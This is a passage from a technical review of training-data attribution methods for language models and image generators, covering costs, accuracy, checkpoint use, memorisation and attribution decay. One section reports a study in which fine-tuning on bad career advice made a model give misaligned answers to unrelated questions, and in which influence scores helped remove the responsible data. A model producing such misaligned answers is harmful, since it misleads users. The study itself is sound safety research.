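Replay generalises this by dividing training into *k* segments, each segment into *k* smaller ones, and so on. For a run of *T* steps, it stores about *k* × log_k(*T*) states and runs training 1 + log_k(*T*) times in total. For Pythia-12B, *k* = 2 would require about 34 stored states (5 TB) and 18 runs, while *k* = 378 would require 756 states (109 TB) and three runs. Differentiating each step takes further compute.

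The reruns must reproduce the original states exactly, so the developer has to fix the data order and every other source of randomness.

### Accuracy and cost per query

In tests that removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation with the retraining results of 0.96 for the small image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. They were also close to the true losses, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were on the wrong scale. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

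Every retrained model used the same starting parameters and data order, so only the removed data could change the result. This setup suits questions about why one particular model behaved as it did. It also eliminates the retraining noise that moves linear datamodeling scores towards zero, so the resulting scores are not comparable with scores from tests that average over different random seeds. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning.

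In practice, running MAGIC for one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for further queries, while MAGIC has to go backwards through training again for each one. For Pythia-12B, 10 to 16 MAGIC queries would take as much compute as a complete performance panel.

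Developers who want to choose training data may need only one query, such as the average loss on a target task. Engstrom and colleagues used derivatives from Replay to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B from the same collections that LESS used. The model scored 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 41.8% when trained on data chosen by LESS and 41.2% when trained on all the data.

### When the derivative is useless

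An exact derivative helps only if a small change in the data has a predictable effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of ordinary training procedures were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They call a training procedure metasmooth if its derivatives change gradually as the training setup changes. To measure this, they train three models with the data changed by zero, one and two small steps in the same direction, then check whether each step moves each parameter the same way.

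Ilyas and Engstrom made the image classifier's training smoother by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. For language models, they added a small constant inside the square root in Adam's formula, because the slope of a square root becomes extremely steep near zero.

Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then gives no scores for data used only in those first steps. An organisation may therefore have to plan for MAGIC before training, or accept scores for a slightly different training procedure.

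Long runs can also make the derivative overflow. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Over the whole run, that would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰, while the largest standard 32-bit number is about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

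Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, and each test used only 12 subsets, too few to distinguish these values from zero.

MAGIC was much more accurate over short stretches of training. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues differentiated through four windows of 100 steps, and the median score was at least 0.99 in three of them and at least 0.86 in the fourth. On the same subsets, comparing gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero. In one test on the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 with a 400-step window and smaller batches, so the longer window may not be the only reason for the drop.

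A window of 100 steps is 0.07% of Pythia's training run. Differentiating through it would take little compute, but the scores would measure the effect on the model at the end of the window, not on the finished model. The scores also apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks of text correlated with the old ones at 0.09 at most.

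### Sharing the cost between queries

Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute scores for a mixture of queries. If the input is twice the gradient of query 1 plus the gradient of query 2, the output is twice the scores for query 1 plus the scores for query 2. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use such mixtures to estimate scores for many queries with fewer backward passes than queries. Each backward pass also needs an extra forward pass through training, which provides the information needed to separate the queries.

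There are two methods for choosing the mixtures, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE minimises the total squared error in the scores, which gives more weight to queries with large scores. SPELL weights every query equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table shows the results for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data. The language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories.

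| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Cutting the number of passes by a factor of five loses about half of MAGIC's accuracy. Each pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 100 passes would still take as much as 300 to 500 runs. Mixing queries therefore does not make the method practical for pretraining.

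*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a method that does not need the queries in advance. It runs forwards through training and tracks how the parameters would respond if all the examples' weights changed together in a random pattern. Researchers can later combine the results from many patterns to predict the effect on any query of removing particular examples.

In the example with A and B, the derivatives were −1 and −2, so raising both weights together changes the query's loss at a rate of −3, while raising A's and lowering B's changes it at a rate of 1. The average of these two rates is −1, which is A's derivative. Reversing the sign of the second rate before averaging gives −2, which is B's. With millions of examples, a limited number of random patterns gives only estimates of the derivatives.

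Gunn's method also tracks the curvature of the response, so it can account for interactions between examples, which methods that add up individual scores cannot do with any amount of compute. For a prediction error of ε, it needs roughly 1/ε² times the compute of one training run and storage for 1/ε² models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 would take on the order of 100 training runs and 100 stored models, but the same runs and models would cover every later query.

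The guarantee depends on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, which requires the more complicated interactions between examples to shrink quickly. Gunn found that the assumption held in a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large one.

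## Whether many checkpoints are needed

In one-pass pretraining, taking gradients from only the final model instead of from six checkpoints saves about as much compute as five training runs. But an example's effect may depend on when the model trained on it, and the final model's gradients do not reflect that timing.

### What extra checkpoints add to TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues tested this on their digit classifier, which was small enough for them to compute TracIn's gradient products at every training step. They used these scores as the reference and measured how well scores from a few checkpoints correlated with them. A single checkpoint from the middle of training gave a higher correlation than the final checkpoint. Adding checkpoints improved the correlation, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly helped more than the same number spaced evenly.

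They explain that gradients become tiny once the loss flattens, so late checkpoints add little. They recommend sampling checkpoints most often where the loss falls fastest, and warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy. Different checkpoints of their CIFAR-10 network also revealed different labelling errors. The 30th ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

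However, the digit test measured scores against TracIn's own definition of influence, which ignores how later training changes an update's effect. A score that disagrees with that definition may still predict the results of retraining better. In the FashionMNIST test by Bae and colleagues, an influence function using only the final model beat TracIn with six checkpoints.

### Why researchers often use only the last checkpoint

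Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, say that researchers often use only the last checkpoint because using several adds substantial overhead. Sometimes researchers have access only to the final model. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes the typical case, in which one party trains the model and another does the attribution. Lesci and colleagues point out that influence functions assume a converged model, which rules out earlier checkpoints.

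Isonuma and Titov checked the two options against retraining. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter T5 model on a mixture of four small datasets, then measured each dataset's true influence by training without it. They repeated this with a second mixture. Besides gradient products, they tested UnTrac-Inv, which trains the final model for a few steps to do worse on the test examples and measures how much the loss on each training dataset rises. The table gives correlations with the true influence, calculated from their published averages.

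| Method | Checkpoints | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient products | Last only | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| TracIn | Every 128 of 512 steps | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| UnTrac-Inv | Last only | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Each correlation covers only four datasets, so the figures are rough. Extra checkpoints made no real difference for one mixture and helped with the other, but a better way of using the final model helped far more. These results concern the effects of whole datasets in a short fine-tuning run, where the final model stays close to the earlier checkpoints.

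Extra checkpoints can also help because averaging over several models reduces noise, a benefit unrelated to when in training the checkpoints were saved. This is why Park and colleagues could replace most of TRAK's independent models with checkpoints from a few runs. Xia and colleagues got better fine-tuning data from four checkpoints than from one, and some of that gain may have come from averaging.

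### Early, middle and late training text

Data value embedding follows an example's update through every later training step, so it can show how influence depends on position. For their 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Wang, Song and colleagues averaged each batch's influence on the finished model's validation loss. They found three periods:

- In a very short period at the start, influence was exceptionally high.
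- Through the early and middle part of training, it was low.
- After that it climbed gradually, and the later the model trained on a text, the more influence the text had.

They attribute the initial peak to large gradients that shrink quickly, so later updates are too small to undo the early ones. Text from the middle of training loses influence because the model learns the same things from similar text later. Text near the end keeps more of its influence because less training follows it.

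A passage's position in training can change which text ranks as most influential. The researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a copy of one training passage, about a military video game, as the query. After the second and third epochs, the original passage ranked as the most influential text. After the first epoch, a passage about war history ranked higher, which the researchers attributed to the original falling in the low period.

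They also tested whether the pattern was useful in practice by choosing training batches whose gradients matched those of validation text. Choosing only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing throughout. Choosing only in the initial peak, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. These results suggest that timing matters when selecting data, although the experiment tested thousands of choices together, not the scores of individual texts.

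The shape of the curve is less certain. Wang, Song and colleagues divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, so the curve exaggerates the effect of text seen when the learning rate was low, such as at the end of training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* found that the method's errors grow with the number of training steps that follow an example, so the initial peak is the least reliable part of the curve.

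The peak could also be consistent with Speck and Shepard's experiment, in which inserting passages 2% of the way through training had no detectable effect on the model's final loss on them. Early text could shape a model's general abilities without the model retaining its wording.

### Movement towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues avoid choosing a query by measuring movement towards the final parameters. For a batch of examples:

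influence = (squared distance to the final parameters before the update) − (squared distance after it)

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (0, 0), and training will end at (4, 0). An update to (1, 1) reduces the squared distance to the endpoint from 16 to 10, so its influence is 6. If training instead ended at (−2, 0), the same update would raise the squared distance from 4 to 10 and have an influence of −6. To divide a batch's influence among its examples, the researchers assume plain gradient descent, although Pythia used Adam.

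They applied this to 18 training runs, comprising six sizes of Pythia and the PolyPythias, which repeat the smaller models with different starting parameters and data orders. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average influence peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Almost no examples had negative influence before step 70,000, but 8–10% did near the end. The hardest-to-predict fifth of the texts had about 25% of the total influence (after rescaling) in the middle of training, compared with 20% early and late.

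The shift from literary to scientific text was less uniform across model sizes. As training went on, scientific and technical text became less common among the lowest-scoring examples in models with at least 410 million parameters, but more common in the two smallest models, perhaps because smaller models go through the same phases more slowly. The highest-scoring examples showed no single trend across all six sizes. Changing the starting parameters had little effect on the patterns, and changing the data order had slightly more.

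The scores depend heavily on the endpoint. Replacing the final parameters with those from step 140,000 left the rankings almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Using step 120,000 lowered the correlation to 0.57, and using step 30,000 gave −0.55. The negative value is partly a result of the test's design, because four of the five intervals compared came after step 30,000, when further training tends to move the model away from its parameters at that step.

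This is good evidence that the kind of text that moves the parameters toward their final values changes during training. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because distance between parameters does not measure the model's behaviour, and the researchers did not check the scores by retraining the model without particular examples.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used retraining in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* to study a toy network that learns which features belong to which animals and plants. Training on "dog" lowered the loss on "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but raised it later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Networks trained without "dog" showed a similar reversal. In another test, removing an example for a short period did the most damage when the example's estimated influence peaked. A score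 from one checkpoint would miss the reversal, although it could still be right about the finished network.

### Did data order affect what Pythia memorised?

Some of Pythia's developers expected the models to memorise text seen later in training more, because the models would have had less time to absorb it into their general knowledge. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues checked this with the same 32-token recitation test as Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues. For the 12-billion-parameter models, they counted the memorised sequences in each successive group of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The counts fit the distribution extremely well, so the researchers concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

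Lesci and colleagues found a recency effect, which contradicts this. They attribute the disagreement to differences in measures and statistics, and there are reasons to think both matter.

A good overall fit to a Poisson distribution can hide a trend. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 4 per group at the start of training to 6 at the end. The counts for the whole run would have a mean of 5 and a variance of about 5.33, compared with a variance of 5 for a true Poisson distribution with the same mean. The difference would be hard to see on a plot of the two distributions, even though memorisation had increased by half. Comparing the two halves of training would easily reveal the increase, because their averages would be 4.5 and 5.5, each from 143,000 groups.

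Exact recitation is also insensitive to small effects. If training on a text lowers its loss by 0.04 per token, the model becomes about 3.6 times as likely to produce a given 32-token continuation. But if the model always chooses the most likely token, its output changes only where the correct token becomes the most likely one. The texts a model can recite are also often repeated or predictable. Shuffling spreads the copies of a repeated text across training, so each position in training would contain roughly as many recitable sequences even if the model remembered recent copies best.

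Other evidence points to a recency effect. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) remeasured the loss on training batches after training, found that their order had a strong effect, and contrasts this with the Pythia result. Wei and colleagues' randomised insertions also showed an advantage for late text. Recency is probably not the only factor, because *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites findings that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

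Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues also recommend placing sensitive text early in training, but for a different reason from Lesci and colleagues. Early placement would give developers a chance to notice the memorisation before training finished.

### Which questions need earlier checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints are needed to find out when a model learned something or what it forgot. If the finished model predicts a text no better than comparable unseen text, it may have memorised the text and then forgotten it, or never memorised it. Telling these cases apart requires measurements from before the training step that used the text, soon after it, and later. Memorisation profiles require earlier checkpoints for the same reason.

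Detecting a recency effect in a finished model requires only the model and the order of its training data, as the re-evaluation curves and the work of Kuditipudi and colleagues both show. The finished model may also contain a record of that order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that its average internal activations for the datasets lined up in training order. Further training on a mixture of the data did not erase the pattern. Because these are averages over whole datasets, they do not show when a single document appeared in training.

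Choosing which data to train on next may not need a long record of training either. In four tests on image classifiers and Llama 3.2-1B, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* scored candidate examples during training by their estimated effect two to ten steps later. Selecting data this way matched or beat using scores computed over a complete earlier run, probably because errors accumulate over many steps.

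The most common motivation for attribution is to explain why a finished model produced a particular output, and whether this requires many checkpoints is unresolved. Removing an example has a definite effect on the finished model, but estimating that effect may still require information about the path training took. SOURCE's advantage on models that had not converged suggests that the path matters. But when Yu and colleagues traced invented facts, changing the loss function improved a method without this information as much as one with it.

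### An experiment that would settle it

The closest existing test is the comparison by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues of MAGIC with gradient products at one checkpoint. But the two methods differ in more than the number of checkpoints, since MAGIC also accounts for curvature and for the optimiser. The researchers left out SOURCE and TrackStar because of the compute required. A decisive test would keep the formula the same and change only the checkpoints:

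1. Pretrain a small language model on its data once, saving frequent checkpoints with the optimiser state.
2. Remove a random 1% of the text from one tenth of the run, and retrain from the start of that tenth with everything else unchanged. Repeat this for about 100 removals spread across the run.
3. Predict the results with one curvature-corrected formula, using the final checkpoint, then the checkpoint nearest each text's training step, then increasing numbers of checkpoints from across the run.
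4. Repeat the predictions with the same numbers of checkpoints taken only from the end of training, to measure how much of any improvement comes from averaging.

If the final checkpoint predicted the effects of removing text from each tenth of the training data as well as the larger sets of checkpoints did, the extra checkpoints would be unnecessary for this purpose. If it failed only for early text, researchers could concentrate their checkpoints early in training. For a model with 152 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, the size of the larger model in the study by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the retraining would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.7% of the compute used to train Pythia-12B. A larger model might behave differently.

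The effects of individual texts may be too erratic for any method to predict over a full run. Repeating some removals after a tiny random change to the parameters would show how much the effects vary. If they varied widely, the comparison would have to use groups of related text, which seem to have more repeatable effects. In the study by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the same kinds of text had the most extreme scores across random seeds. After the removal of all the worked arithmetic examples over eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the removal of the same amount of random text.

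## Whether scores for single examples can be trusted

An influence score for one document predicts how leaving that document out of training would change the model. This prediction is hard to check, even with unlimited access to the model, because the effect of removing one document depends on the rest of the training data and is often smaller than the random differences between training runs.

### Overlapping texts and noisy runs

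Suppose ten near-copies of a page teach a model a fact, and each copy halves the distance between the model's loss on the fact and a floor of 0.5. The loss is 4.0 with no copies and 0.503 with ten. Removing one copy raises the loss by 0.003, and removing all ten raises it by 3.5. Each leave-one-out score is correct, but the ten scores add up to only 1% of the copies' joint effect.

Texts can also complement each other. If one page gives the village where a singer was born and another gives the village's country, a model may need both to name the singer's country of birth. Removing either page then leaves the model unable to answer, so each page gets credit for the whole effect, and the two scores add up to twice the joint effect.

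Noise makes small effects expensive to measure. Suppose removing a document changes the loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. Researchers would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the difference in average loss to reach twice its standard error. At $1.6 million for one pretraining run of Olmo 3 32B, checking that one score would cost about $2.5 billion. Fixing the seed and the data order, as in the tests of MAGIC, removes most of this noise, but the result then applies to only one run.

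The linear datamodeling score tests many examples at once but still takes hundreds of training runs, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*. Researchers therefore use substitutes. They train the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring example, search for text they have planted or can identify, or remove whole groups of examples from the fine-tuning data and retrain.

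### One more training step

For each fact, Chang and colleagues took the ten passages ranked highest by TrackStar and by each of two other search methods. They applied the one-step test to these passages, measuring the rise in the probability of the correct answer. A separate model judged whether each passage stated the fact, with an error rate of 11–13% in a manual check. The table gives the results for all of C4.

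| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search found statements of the fact more often, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. The same happened in a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. Training on a sentence that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's top results.

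Some of TrackStar's passages support an answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Others mention only the answer and may have made the model more likely to name it in general. A few seem to be errors, such as a podcast about gaming and comics that ranked first for a question about where Cadillac was founded. As the models grew and trained for longer, more of the influential passages stated the fact, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of search.

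The one-step test favours methods like TrackStar, which rank passages by their gradients at the final checkpoint, because the test takes a step based on the same gradient. It also measures the effect of adding a passage again, while attribution is usually about what would have happened without it. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have a tiny gradient by the end and do badly on the test, even if the model would never have learned the fact without that passage.

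Results from small searches may not hold in large ones. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distracting sentences per fact and measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Training on its top results from the full search slightly lowered the probability of the answer.

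### Comparisons with simpler methods

The DATE-LM benchmark measures how useful attribution methods are for choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues compared these methods with keyword search, classifiers and activation similarity, which compares a model's internal activations on two texts. The table shows the best gradient method and the best alternative for selected tests. Higher scores are better in every row.

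| Test | Best gradient method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining text: average accuracy of a 1B model at 30,000 steps | 50.3 (gradient similarity) | 50.6 (classifier for educational value) |
| Choosing fine-tuning data: Llama 3 8B on MMLU | 60.0 (LESS) | 62.4 (weighted activation similarity) |
| Finding unsafe examples among ordinary chats: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 (LESS) | 0.99 (activation similarity) |
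| The same, with safe refusals added | 0.44 (gradient similarity) | 0.82 (WildGuard, a safety classifier) |
| Tracing altered facts: Pythia 1B | 0.50 (LESS) | 0.38 (activation similarity) |
| Tracing altered facts: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.626 (gradient similarity) | 0.625 (activation similarity) |

For choosing pretraining text, every method beat random selection, but by less than one point. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much compute as random selection, and the educational classifier took 1.07 times as much. For choosing fine-tuning data, LESS did no better than random selection, which averaged 60.2 on MMLU. Xia and colleagues reported clear gains from LESS with an older model and a different pool of data, so its usefulness seems to depend on the model and the pool.

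Finding unsafe examples became much harder when the training data also included refusals of harmful requests. The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, and the gradient methods often flagged them. Removing the refusals would have made the model less safe. WildGuard classifies each example by its content, without using the trained model, and its score hardly changed.

Gradient methods did best at tracing facts. To stop keyword search from just matching names, Jiao and colleagues replaced some of the names in the training data with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The methods then had to find the examples that had taught the model the false version. For Pythia 1B, gradient methods found half of the supporting examples in their first 50 results, far more than the other methods found. For the largest model, activation similarity did as well as gradient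 methods. Jiao and colleagues also removed high-scoring examples and retrained the models, whose factual answers changed more when gradient methods had chosen the examples.

### What high-scoring texts share with the query

A high score could reflect the property a researcher cares about or something that accompanies it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, separated the two by training pairs of GPT-2 models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without any sentence they could identify as having a given property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Then they searched about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

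The properties included four grammatical patterns, such as reflexive pronouns. To isolate a pattern, the researchers scored each training sentence against a correct test sentence ("The boy hurt himself") and an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"), then subtracted the second score from the first. With the largest corpus, 5.6 billion tokens, the best method's share of correct results was as follows:

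- 86% for sentences like "There are few cars"
- up to 51% for questions like "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore", which usually need a negative
- 30% for reflexive pronouns
- 35% for facts, or 26% in a separate model trained on Wikipedia

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity without a curvature correction was always the weakest. But keyword search found reflexive pronouns every time, presumably because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun. For reflexives and for words like "anymore", the influence methods worked well only when they were given the incorrect sentence as well as the correct one. Someone investigating an unexpected output would first have to write a suitable alternative to contrast it with.

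Many of the remaining results were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top results, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling gradients to unit length, which keeps long texts from ranking too high but gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

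The experiment also shows how redundant ordinary text is. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one, and a model trained on the remaining text still got about 400 right. It may have learned them from sentences that the filter missed, or inferred them from related facts. For each of these 400 facts, even a perfect leave-one-out score would probably be close to zero for every sentence that states it. The researchers trained only one pair of models for each test, so some of the differences between the models may be due to chance.

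Answer format can also dominate the scores. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They compared the directions of the gradients using a similarity score, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about 0 when the same benchmark was written in two very different formats. The pattern held for eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining onwards.

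Kim and colleagues found the same preference in the data that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS. Examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common among those chosen for the multiple-choice test MMLU as in the whole pool. This weakens the claim that LESS selects examples for the reasoning a task requires rather than for their surface form, although Xia and colleagues found individual cases where it seemed to. The scores may still be accurate, because practice with a format can lower the loss on a test that uses it, but a high score doesn't show that the example taught the model the subject.

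### Averaging and testing groups

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, judged TrackStar's scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support an ability. They sampled 5.7 million documents from the training data of Olmo 3 7B and sorted them into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Most groups had 10,000 documents. If the errors in individual scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would reduce the noise by a factor of 100. Averaging would not reduce an error that all the documents in a group share, such as a bias toward their format.

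On average, documentation had the highest influence on a science reasoning test and on tests of scientific and social-science knowledge. But for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, the most influential formats were customer support and question-and-answer pages, and literature was a helpful topic. All four tests are multiple choice, so answer format alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

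Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by making the model unlearn documents, training a small set of added parameters to make it worse at predicting them. Within each topic, they compared the effects of unlearning high-scoring documents and random ones. For SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage. The evidence for this was weak for scientific knowledge, and the difference was not significant for social-science knowledge. For science reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The averages may therefore identify useful regions of the corpus for one ability but not for another. Unlearning is only a rough substitute for retraining without the documents, since it changes a model that has already learned from them.

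Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it, which allows a stronger test. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. They then scored the training examples, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned again. They ran each test with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

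| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

WildGuard was less useful here. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. All the examples were bad advice, so a classifier that separates bad advice from good could not help much. When half of the data was good advice, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly and was competitive with influence scores as a filter.

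The scores were informative across the whole ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. The model trained on the highest-scoring group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a model trained on a random tenth of the examples, and the model trained on the lowest-scoring group was about 20 points below. The rate showed a clear downward trend as scores fell, though it did not drop at every step.

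Scores from fine-tuning runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings hardly agreed between the small models that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained model and lasts only a few hundred steps, which gives runs less opportunity to diverge. Scores from different models agreed much less, and some of the correlations were negative for two of the three advice datasets. Scores computed with another model were also worse for filtering.

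This is good evidence that influence scores can guide the removal of hundreds of fine-tuning examples. It does not show that any one example's score is right, because each group contained at least 590 examples and errors in individual scores could cancel out.

### Attribution decay in image generators

Attribution methods may fail to find an influential example because none exists. Dai and Gifford (2026) argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that this is common for image generators trained on enough data. They built generators from many smaller components, each trained on a different part of the data. Switching off every component trained on a particular image gives the exact output of a generator trained without that image, with no retraining.

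Dai and Gifford studied 24 image generators trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). For each generated image, they produced every version that would result from removing one training item and measured how far the most different version was from the original. This distance shrank as the training set grew, following a power law. The article calls this decline attribution decay. With enough data, removing every work by one artist often left the output unchanged.

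The unusual design could have caused the decay, since a generator made of many parts may depend less on any one image. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained 1,282 separate models on smaller datasets and found the decay there too. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so it was not only due to each item being a smaller share of a larger dataset.

Large groups of training images still affect a generator's outputs. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test that removes the top 2% of training images for each output, retrains the generator and starts again from the same random noise. The output changes when the images that support it are removed, but stays nearly identical when images are removed at random. Dai said in an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists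 find* (Yavuz, 2026) that a generator might still imitate a famous painting after a developer removed the original, because parodies and other derivative images would remain in the data.

MIT calls it an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in language models. The argument from redundancy should apply to them too, because web text repeats common facts, phrases and arguments many times. The argument is consistent with the 400 Wikipedia facts that remained after filtering, and with the scan by Grosse and colleagues, in which no single training sequence had a large effect on the responses they plotted. For such outputs, a list of the top ten documents would be misleading even if every score were correct.

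The conclusion that outputs are unattributable should not apply to text found in only one document. A model that recites a private letter must have learned it from a copy of the letter, and would be extremely unlikely to recite it if every copy were removed from the training data. Meeus and colleagues measured higher self-influence for unique records, which is consistent with this.

Measuring a language model's loss can reveal smaller effects than comparing its outputs. Comparing outputs, like testing for exact recitation, misses any change in probability too small to alter the wording. Such a small effect might not matter in a copyright dispute over one sentence, but it could help a developer choose among millions of similar pages.

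## What has been run on large models, and at what price

Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, estimated what it would take to run influence functions over the whole pretraining corpus of a frontier language model, with around 100 billion parameters and 100 billion training examples. Their plan was to compute each example's gradient once, compress it to 16,384 numbers and search the stored gradients whenever a query arrived. They estimated that:

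- Computing the gradients would take about as much compute as one epoch of training.
- Storing them for 60 billion sequences would take about 1 petabyte, far more than the model itself.
- Each query would need one new gradient and a search whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

They concluded that this no longer looked infeasible for a large AI company. But nobody had tried it on a frontier model, and they knew of no scalable way to check whether the results were accurate.

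### Checking the estimate

Measured speeds support the compute figure. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC, including its curvature estimate, on a 32-billion-parameter model at about 2,060 tokens per second on each Nvidia H200 GPU. Olmo 3 32B trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100, which has similar arithmetic speed. On a 110-billion-parameter model, four H200s processed 5.6 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, 60 billion sequences would take about 12 million GPU-hours, or $24 million at the $2 per H100-hour used for Olmo 3. This projection is rough because each timing covers only 512 sequences.

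The storage figure depends on how finely a developer divides the text, since each piece gets one compressed gradient whatever its length. It also assumes one byte per number, and 32-bit numbers would take up 3.9 petabytes. The estimate's 60 billion pieces far exceed the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data after de-duplication. An index of those documents would take up 330 TB at TrackStar's 65,536 numbers per document, which is four times as many as in the estimate. The one-bit method of Heo and colleagues would need about 90 TB, at the size per example they used for a 13-billion-parameter model.

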